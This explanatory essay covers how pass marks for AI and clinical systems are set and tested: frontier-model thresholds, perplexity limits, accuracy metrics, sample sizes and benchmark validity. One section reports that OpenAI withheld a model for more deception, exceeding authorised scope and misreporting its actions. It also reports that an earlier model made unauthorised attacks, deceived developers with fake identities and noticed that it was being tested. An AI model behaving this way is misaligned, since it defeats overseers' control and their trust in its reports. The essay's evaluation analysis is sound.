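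OpenAI's framework also shows how hard it is to make every tier measurable. The company describes most of its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory", and it has barely begun to define any for harmful manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand. That may be right for an election influence campaign, for example, which depends on how people use the model, but monitoring will produce evidence only after the campaign has started.

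### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to a quotation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and one of whether it reported what it had done.

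OpenAI does not appear to have published this bar beforehand. Its May framework describes how well a model at each tier could evade detection, but it sets no limit on how often a model may deceive people or exceed its instructions. A model that is very good at deception might still rarely attempt it. The press reports don't give a pass mark either, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have released one that did slightly better.

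If the bar was only to do no worse than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 25 days earlier, it was a weak one. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. If each model only had to match the last, one bad release would lower the standard for all later ones.

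OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a major launch the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson agrees but thinks it "negligent and naive" to let any private company make this decision. Customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors that are further behind have even more reason to ignore a bad result.

The decision was also easier than a withdrawal because no customer depended on the model yet. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A failed drug would rarely return to the market so quickly, but software developers can try to fix a fault and test again. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new version passed the test that the old one failed.

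### A classified threshold

The US government now has its own threshold, but it is secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

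Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. This is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a compulsory licence. Exceeding the threshold therefore does not mean that a model has failed. The government gets time to examine the model and prepare its defences, but the order gives it no power to stop the release.

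The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody is well placed to catch an error. The federation, a science policy organisation, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It argues that these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers.

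This would be an improvement, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking. The government has a good reason to keep its test tasks secret, because developers could train their models on published tasks and attackers might learn from them. But it could still publish a general description of the threshold and the number of models that had reached it.

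Some people want the government to go much further. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called for FDA-style approval of AI, as Entrepreneur reported in October 2026. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. That would address part of Jackson's complaint. But an evaluation only informs the decision, and approval regulation would also require a regulator with the power to refuse a release.

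### Perplexity as a shared limit

In late November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change as people became more confident about safety. One argument for a shared rule is that a company slowing down alone loses ground to competitors, which was also Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise.

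The proposal needs a way to measure how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, predicting each word was like choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going below it.

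Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It keeps falling by small amounts as models improve, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly every question right. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. To compare models fairly, developers would have to use the same text, divide it into words or tokens the same way, and make sure it wasn't in any model's training data.

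Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thinks it is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also game the measure by making the model slightly less confident in its predictions, which would raise its perplexity but leave its useful abilities mostly intact.

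The objection about reinforcement learning is particularly serious because OpenAI had just made monitoring compulsory for that kind of training on its most capable models. A limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous at the same perplexity. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so he does not seem to object to shared measurement itself.

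OpenAI's proposal partly allows for these problems. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity might work reasonably well as a trigger for closer examination, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is safe. The EU AI Act uses training compute as a similar trigger, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

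OpenAI wants the first safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't set the limit or said what a developer must do to pass. Until developers agree on both, a company could sign up to the proposal without knowing which of its models it would have to hold back.

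## Who should choose the measure, and where should the bar stand?

Developers who agreed to use perplexity as a measure would still have to decide how much capability is too much. Any pass mark depends on similar judgements about which errors matter and how much harm is acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines these judgements in the AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy. It describes four choices that every evaluator makes: selecting metrics, balancing them, finding representative data and setting a threshold. Its example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but the invented hospital made the same choices when it wrote the rule for its alert tool.

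### Selecting metrics

Melanoma is so rare that software which always answered "no melanoma" could be about 99.8% accurate across the whole population, so that score alone wouldn't show that an app can detect melanoma.

Accuracy would be a poor measure for the hospital too. Of its 1,000 patients, 40 deteriorate. The tool catches 32 of them and correctly raises no alert for 864 others, so it is right for 89.6% of patients. A tool that never raised an alert would be right for 96%, so a hospital that judged tools by accuracy would choose it, even though it would miss all 40 patients who deteriorate.

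This happens because accuracy treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad. An evaluator can give missed patients more weight, but then has to decide how much more. The alert tool catches 32 patients and raises 96 false alarms, so it is worth having only if missing a patient is more than three times as bad as a wasted visit. By setting its limit at three false alarms per correct alert, the hospital has in effect decided that catching a patient is worth at most three wasted visits. That limit seems very low when catching a patient might save a life, although a hospital with too few nurses may be unable to handle more false alarms.

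Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people object to weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system at all. The objection is understandable, but a hospital makes that trade-off whenever it chooses a limit, even if it refuses to discuss it.

### Balancing several metrics

Developers often combine metrics into one score. A common one is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

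F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The hospital's tool has a precision of 25% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 score is 0.38. A tool with a precision of 80% and a recall of 25% would get the same score, although it would miss 30 of the 40 deteriorating patients instead of eight. Developers can adjust the formula to favour recall, but the adjustment is not linear, and an auditor would struggle to tell from the score what the developer had prioritised.

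The hospital avoided this by setting separate thresholds for missed patients and false alarms. It still had to decide how strict each threshold should be, but anyone who reads the rule can see those decisions and dispute them.

### Finding representative data

A test predicts how a system will perform only if the test data represent the people it will be used on. Developers often try to achieve this by matching the proportions of certain groups, such as men and women. Matching several characteristics at once is harder. A test set could be half women and half people over 75 and still contain no women over 75, so the test would miss a serious failure in that group. Other differences, such as the cameras used to photograph melanomas, are easy to overlook.

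Even with good data, an average can hide a group for whom the system makes things worse. Suppose the hospital's nurses currently catch 65% of deteriorating patients without the tool, and the results by age are as follows:

| Patients | Number who deteriorate | Nurses catch | Tool catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or younger | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| Over 75 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| All | 40 | 26 (65%) | 32 (80%) |

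The tool passes its threshold and easily beats the nurses overall. But if the hospital relied on the tool instead of the nurses' checks, it would miss three more of its ten oldest patients.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for specific groups, but it doesn't require the system to reach the same threshold for each group. The hospital could name groups in advance and require the tool to do at least as well as current practice for every one. Naming them beforehand would rule out the kind of search that led Covis to its 87 women.

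### What should the system be compared with?

The right threshold depends partly on the job the system will do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that melanoma software which replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. The alert tool could be useful with a sensitivity of 60% if the nurses kept doing all their usual checks, but it would be dangerous if the hospital cut those checks to save money.

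The same tool can pass or fail depending on the comparator. In this table, the hospital's most experienced nurse catches 90% of deteriorating patients:

| Comparator | Does the tool pass with 80%? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice (65%) | Yes | Bad current practice makes the test easy |
| Best human (90%) | No | The best nurse cannot watch every patient |
| No system (0%) | Yes | Almost any tool passes, so its harms need a separate test |
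| Absolute limit (80%) | Yes, just | It may exclude a tool that is better than what patients have now |

Current practice is usually the best comparator because it is what patients will get if the hospital rejects the tool. Comparing the tool with the best human makes sense only when people would otherwise have access to that person. Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard is a compromise, set between the average driver and the best one.

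An absolute limit is useful for harms that nobody should have to accept, even if current practice is just as bad. Unlike a standard based on current practice, it also doesn't become easier to meet when a hospital lets its existing service decline.

### A rule for setting the bar

After deciding what counts as a good system, people still need to decide how sure they must be that a system is good before accepting it. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) studied the similar problem of whether a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that the doctor should treat the patient if the probability of disease exceeds a threshold that depends on the treatment's benefits and harms.

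The same arithmetic can apply to AI systems. Let p be the probability that a system is good, B the benefit of admitting a good one, and H the harm of admitting a bad one. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Admitting the system is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, which means:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a bad system would do four times as much harm as a good one would do good, p must exceed 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the regulator reliably withdraws bad systems early enough to prevent three quarters of that harm, H falls to equal B, and p only has to exceed 0.5.

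These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured B and H this neatly for a real system. But in general, a regulator that can remove bad systems quickly and dependably is justified in making entry easier and taking more chances on promising ones.

The bar can be lower only if withdrawal is dependable. A regulator might admit systems with a 60% chance of being good because it expects to prevent three quarters of the harm from bad ones. If court cases and delays mean that it prevents only a quarter, it should have required a 75% chance, and the systems it admits will on average do more harm than good. The FDA had the power to withdraw Makena, but did not do so until 12 years after approving it.

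Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which evidence keeps arriving after a product goes on sale. In their model, the regulator should demand stronger evidence before approval if nobody will withdraw the product later, other things being equal. They consider prior approval the natural tool for activities that are very costly to undo, such as oil drilling in sensitive areas.

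Later review can also have drawbacks. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) works out when the expense of undoing a decision means a regulator should promise not to reconsider it. Such a promise makes more sense for a merger of two companies than for an alert tool that a hospital can switch off.

### What the rule leaves out

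The rule adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them. In the example with two age groups, the tool catches nine more of the younger patients and three fewer of the older ones. Under the rule this is a gain of six, but the older patients might reasonably disagree. A supplier's profits could also outweigh an injury to someone who never chose the product.

Withdrawing the alert tool would protect future patients but couldn't bring back anyone who had died because of it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably withdraw the model. A regulator should therefore lower the bar only to the extent that withdrawal would prevent harm.

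The bar also depends on the values of whoever makes the decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor to the medical version for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment. If someone weighs harm twice as heavily as the original calculation assumed, the bar rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.

Finally, nobody knows p. A supplier might honestly put it at 0.9 and a critic at 0.4, and the rule can't settle their disagreement. Pauker and Kassirer partly dealt with uncertainty by using two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further testing above the higher one, and orders a test in between. A regulator could likewise reject the least promising systems, admit the most promising and require a trial of the rest.

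### The case against delay

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* quoted Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, on a possible order for vetting AI models. He suggested that models that might create security vulnerabilities should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies that drug regulation has killed people by keeping good medicines from them. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers killed thousands of people a year, and calls the people who die waiting for treatments an "invisible graveyard".

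These estimates come from opponents of the FDA's approach, and the essay doesn't compare them with the number of people the agency protected from bad drugs. But it makes a good point about incentives. The public blames officials who approve a harmful drug and rarely notices when they delay a useful one. If B and H are equal, the right bar is 0.5, but an official who gives the lost benefits a quarter of their proper weight would set it at 0.8.

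The essay also argues that approval would be far too slow for AI, since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and a model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the figure for drugs covers everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials. Still, if a model lasts ten months, even a 90-day review takes up almost a third of that time.

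The US government has already delayed one release. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* relays a report that the administration cleared a general launch on 8 July, 12 days later. The delay was more an inconvenience than a disaster for OpenAI, but it would be harder on a company with one product and little money.

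Cost is a further problem for small companies. *AI and Health Care*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that testing and paperwork cost a few hundred thousand dollars for the simplest medical software that needs FDA clearance, and tens of millions for a complex high-risk device. A $300,000 bill is 30% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 million and 0.03% for one that takes in $1 billion. Henry and colleagues cite work by Carpenter showing that larger and older drug companies may get quicker approval even when the regulator isn't biased in their favour.

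The Cato Institute adds that companies avoid these costs by building less useful products. It argues that OpenAI limited ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's health records, to general wellness so that the FDA would not treat it as a medical device. If so, patients lost a tool that might have helped with diagnosis, and a list of rejected products would not include it.

Strict approval can also discourage companies from starting research, because they pay for the tests but receive only part of the benefit to society. In a 2021 version of their model, Henry and colleagues therefore recommend more lenient standards for products whose benefits go largely to people other than the company. A cheap and accurate sepsis tool might be such a product.

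*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for software that generates text could be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. This objection is more plausible for a chatbot than for a tool that alerts nurses.

### Replies to the case against delay

The simplest way to keep approval from slowing down the whole economy is to test only dangerous systems. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares the Act's risk tiers to a principle from safety engineering, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company must keep reducing a serious risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Spam filters and most other AI systems fall into the lowest tier and have no duties under the Act. Tiers don't help a small company whose product belongs in a high tier, however.

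Conditional approval lets people use a promising system while its supplier gathers evidence, as accelerated approval does for drugs. This reduces the harm caused by delay, but by the rule above it is a good idea only if the regulator can in practice withdraw systems that fail.

The Cato Institute proposes a looser version for chatbots that people use for medical advice. The FDA would choose not to enforce its device rules against developers that were open about their products, sent it regular performance updates and reported harm to patients. Reports of harm would include visible mistakes but few missed diagnoses. Cato also praises the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which should appeal to both sides because they speed up updates by setting the tests in advance.

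Lawmakers can also give the reviewer a deadline. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the White House cut its proposed review of frontier models from 90 days to 30 before President Trump signed the order in June. The delay before a public launch can still be longer than 30 days, because developers usually give a model to trusted partners first.

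If a regulator has a deadline for deciding on a system, the rules need to say what happens when it misses that deadline. Automatic approval means an understaffed regulator will let dangerous systems through, while automatic refusal gives the regulator little reason to hurry. It would be reasonable to approve moderate-risk systems by default, hold back the most dangerous ones, and require the regulator to publish its reasons for any delay.

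Publishing the test would help small companies more than shortening it. The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely excluded smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked it to publish the framework. A small company can't prepare for a test that only its larger competitors have seen. Governments could also charge small companies lower fees and pay for shared test data.

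### Who should set the bar?

The developer knows the system best but gains the most from an easy test. The AI Act still leaves most of the choices to the provider. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more doubtful, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgments and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates. They expect the standard on accuracy to cover how to choose and document a metric, but not how good a score has to be. Their doubts seem justified, since engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide how many patients a system may miss.

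Buyers know their own patients and staff. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic hospitals build and use themselves. The hospitals would still be regulated, but they would not have to meet the rules for commercial devices. This could suit a large hospital with its own statisticians, but a smaller one may not be able to check a supplier's claims, and any hospital might accept a worse tool because it saves on wages.

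A regulator can set the same minimum for everyone and has to answer to elected politicians, but it loses much of this advantage if it works in secret. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from public access on 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order ruling out compulsory licences. The think tank accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use such power to punish a company he disliked. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

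The people affected have the best claim to decide which harms are worth accepting, because they will suffer them. But they may disagree. For example, patients might want more alerts while nurses want fewer. A patient can weigh the risks of a treatment and refuse it, but an alert tool has one setting for the whole ward, so somebody has to settle the disagreement. Also, few patients will know how to check a supplier's statistics.

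It is probably best to divide the work. A standards body can define how to count alerts, and a regulator can publish a minimum that hospitals may tighten but not relax. Before the hypothetical hospital sees any results, a panel of patients and nurses could decide how many wasted visits they would accept to catch one more deteriorating patient. The supplier would provide data and explain what its tool could do, but would not vote.

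## How much testing does a verdict need, and when does a pass mislead?

A panel of patients and nurses can choose a threshold, but the hospital then needs enough cases to tell whether the tool meets it. If the threshold is 80%, a tool that catches 32 of the 40 patients who deteriorate in six months just passes. With so few cases, a tool that really catches only 70% of deteriorating patients would pass by luck about one time in nine, and one that really catches 85% would fail about one time in seven.

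### How many patients does the hospital need?

Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is 85% and the hospital wants to show that it is above 80%. The hospital accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a tool that only reaches 80%, and it wants an 80% chance of passing this better one. With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.85, the number of deteriorating patients it needs is:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

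n = [(1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.357) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 470

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square roots reflect how much results vary by chance from patient to patient. Only 4% of patients deteriorate, so the hospital needs 470 ÷ 0.04, or about 11,800 patients in all, which would take about six years at 2,000 patients a year.

| True sensitivity | Deteriorating patients needed | All patients needed | Time in this hospital |
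|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 3,070 | 76,600 | 38 years |
| 85% | 470 | 11,800 | 6 years |
| 90% | 107 | 2,700 | 16 months |

A supplier can prove in little more than a year that an excellent tool exceeds the threshold, but may never be able to prove this for a tool that barely does. Twelve similar hospitals could pool their patients and test the 85% tool in six months, provided it works about equally well in all of them.

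Testing age groups separately takes even longer. A quarter of the hospital's deteriorating patients are over 75, so equally good evidence about them alone would require about 47,000 patients.

If the hospital kept both its six-month deadline and this standard of proof, the tool would have to catch at least 38 of the 40 patients. A tool with a true sensitivity of 85% would do that only about 5% of the time. Six months is long enough to identify a tool that misses half the patients, since it would almost never catch 80% of the 40, but too short to distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one.

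### Inconclusive results and repeated looks

The tool caught 32 of 40 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 90% for its sensitivity. The hospital can't tell from this whether the true figure is above or below 80%, so its rule should state in advance what happens after an inconclusive result.

One answer is to treat an unclear result as a failure, as Germany does when the maker of a provisionally listed health app can't show a benefit. This suits a tool that could do serious harm, but it would remove many good tools from small hospitals. The hospital could instead allow one extension, with a fixed number of extra patients, and remove the tool if the result is still unclear. Without a limit on extensions, the supplier would again have no deadline.

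The hospital will also be tempted to check the figures as they come in and declare success as soon as they look good. This makes a false pass more likely, because a mediocre tool has several chances to pass by luck. If the hospital tests at the 2.5% level five times, at equal intervals, a tool that reaches only 80% has about a 7% chance of passing at some point. The hospital can bring the total risk back to 2.5% by planning the five tests beforehand and using a stricter level of about 0.8% for each.

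If patients appear to be dying because of the tool, the hospital shouldn't wait for the planned end of the test. It can set a separate rule for stopping early at signs of harm, and accept that it will sometimes switch off a harmless tool.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Some criteria concern events that should almost never happen, and a test may record none. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A system with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if Utah's acne-prescribing AI made no serious mistakes with its first 100 patients, the state could only conclude that the rate of serious mistakes was probably below 3%.

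In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the exact version of this formula to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

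Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is much harder. If they really caused 20% fewer deaths, the company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion.

Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars by December 2025. At RAND's assumed pace, they would cover 275 million miles in five months, though 11 billion would still take 17 years. These cars were already on public roads without drivers, so the evidence comes too late to help decide whether to allow them there.

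A company can get an answer sooner by counting something more common than deaths. Proving a 20% reduction in reported crashes would take 65 million miles of driving. However, a car could pass this test by having fewer minor collisions, even if it had more fatal ones. The comparison may also be unfair to the company, because human drivers may leave as many as 60% of crashes unreported, while a driverless car records every one.

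Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't "drive their way to safety" and will need simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies as well. They also warn that demanding too much proof could delay safer cars.

### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had made a more general version of the argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is even stricter than aviation's usual limit. If the system just met that target, testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see one failure. That is more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

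They then rule out two shortcuts. The first is to fix each error as it appears and predict the final failure rate from the trend. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six errors had cut one program's failure rate to less than one in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

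The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers would again need an impossibly long test to prove that joint failures were rare enough.

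The argument is strongest for systems that act many times a second. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in about 16 months. But they would need to know the right answer for each of more than 400 million inputs.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, accepting a less demanding target or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither. Aviation regulators mostly chose the second and check how manufacturers develop their software. A hospital can still test whether a tool catches 80% of patients, but a good test record alone is not enough to support a claim of near-perfect safety.

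### Does an update need a new test?

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini notes that RAND's estimate also assumes the cars are used in the same way throughout (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers). A car that gets new software every month never builds up 275 million miles with one version. The hospital has the same problem if its supplier updates the tool every year, because the test takes six years.

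Buyers may not know that a supplier has updated its model. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested an OpenAI model under the name "chat-latest", which OpenAI can point to another model at any time. Someone who repeated their test under that name might be testing a different model. A contract should therefore require the supplier to identify each version and announce changes.

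Repeating the whole test after every update would be too expensive and would make suppliers reluctant to fix faults. The hospital could instead run the old and new versions on the same stored patient records. If the two versions are equally good and disagree about 5% of deteriorating patients, the hospital would need records from about 980 deteriorating patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two percentage points. If it tested the versions on separate groups, it would need about 6,300 such patients in each.

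Stored records can't show how nurses respond, so a change to how alerts look or when they appear may need a new live test. Predetermined change control plans are useful because the company has to decide in advance which test each kind of change needs.

Repeated attempts raise the risk of a false pass, just as measuring many outcomes does. If a supplier submits ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 80%, and each gets a new test with a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The evaluator should count the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

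### Leaked questions and shortcuts

A larger test gives a more precise score, but the score may not measure the ability the test was meant to measure. With language models, a common reason is that the test has leaked into the training data, which includes huge amounts of internet text and may contain published benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and would get 60% of unfamiliar ones right. It will score about 72% instead of 60%, and a test of 10,000 questions with the same share of leaks would overstate its ability by about as much.

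This can happen without intent to cheat. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leaks more likely. When researchers wrote new problems like those in a popular benchmark of school maths, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the originals had leaked. Developers can also fit their methods to a benchmark without seeing its answers, by keeping whatever changes raise the score.

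A system may also find a shortcut in the test data. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes software that was excellent at telling pictures of ships from pictures of horses, but relied on the backgrounds and on watermarks naming the pictures' sources. It would have kept passing any test made of similar pictures, however large.

### Does the test measure what the supplier claims?

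Researchers use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of arithmetic can support the claim that a model works as a calculator, but it is weak evidence that the model is intelligent. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

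Benchmarks often don't match the qualities they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed benchmark papers and found that 78% defined the quality they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so many of the differences they reported may have been due to chance.

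The review covered conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so newer tests may be better. But the problem remains as models improve. For instance, an exam taken without calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

A valid test can also go out of date as patients and hospital practice change. The comparator can change too. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a driverless car that still had the 1994 rate in 2013 would have been much worse than human drivers. A criterion based on current practice therefore needs a date for measuring that practice again.

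### Chatbots and members of the public

Andrew Bean, who led the benchmark review, also led a randomised trial that shows how misleading a test without users can be. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes the design. Doctors helped write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in a scenario and what to do about it. Some used one of the models, and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

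| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines identified it correctly more than 40% of the time.

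Many participants left out important details. Some ignored a correct suggestion, and the models often mixed good advice with bad. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. One participant told GPT-4o about suddenly developing "the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to seek urgent help. Another described similar symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and got advice to rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal.

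A regulator that had set a pass mark of 90% for identifying conditions would have passed the models and given patients something no better than a search engine. It might have noticed the problem from the models' own score for choosing the right action, which was only 56.3% even when they were given the full scenario.

The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The models were the best available in late 2024, but that was two years and several generations ago.

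Newer studies suggest that the problem has changed but not gone away. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted conversations that began with vague complaints such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In nine of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent symptoms first, no first reply gave such advice. With or without the instruction, the models corrected nearly all the unsafe plans the scripted patients mentioned. The demonstration was small and involved no real patients, but it is a good reason to test the finished product, including its instructions, and not just the model.

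In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), language models and doctors in training questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%. The models tested included GPT-4o, so the result partly reflects older technology.

Another trial found a large benefit from using a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students probably know better than most people which details to give a chatbot and which answers to doubt. A pass with medical students is therefore weak evidence that a product will work for the general public, and vice versa.

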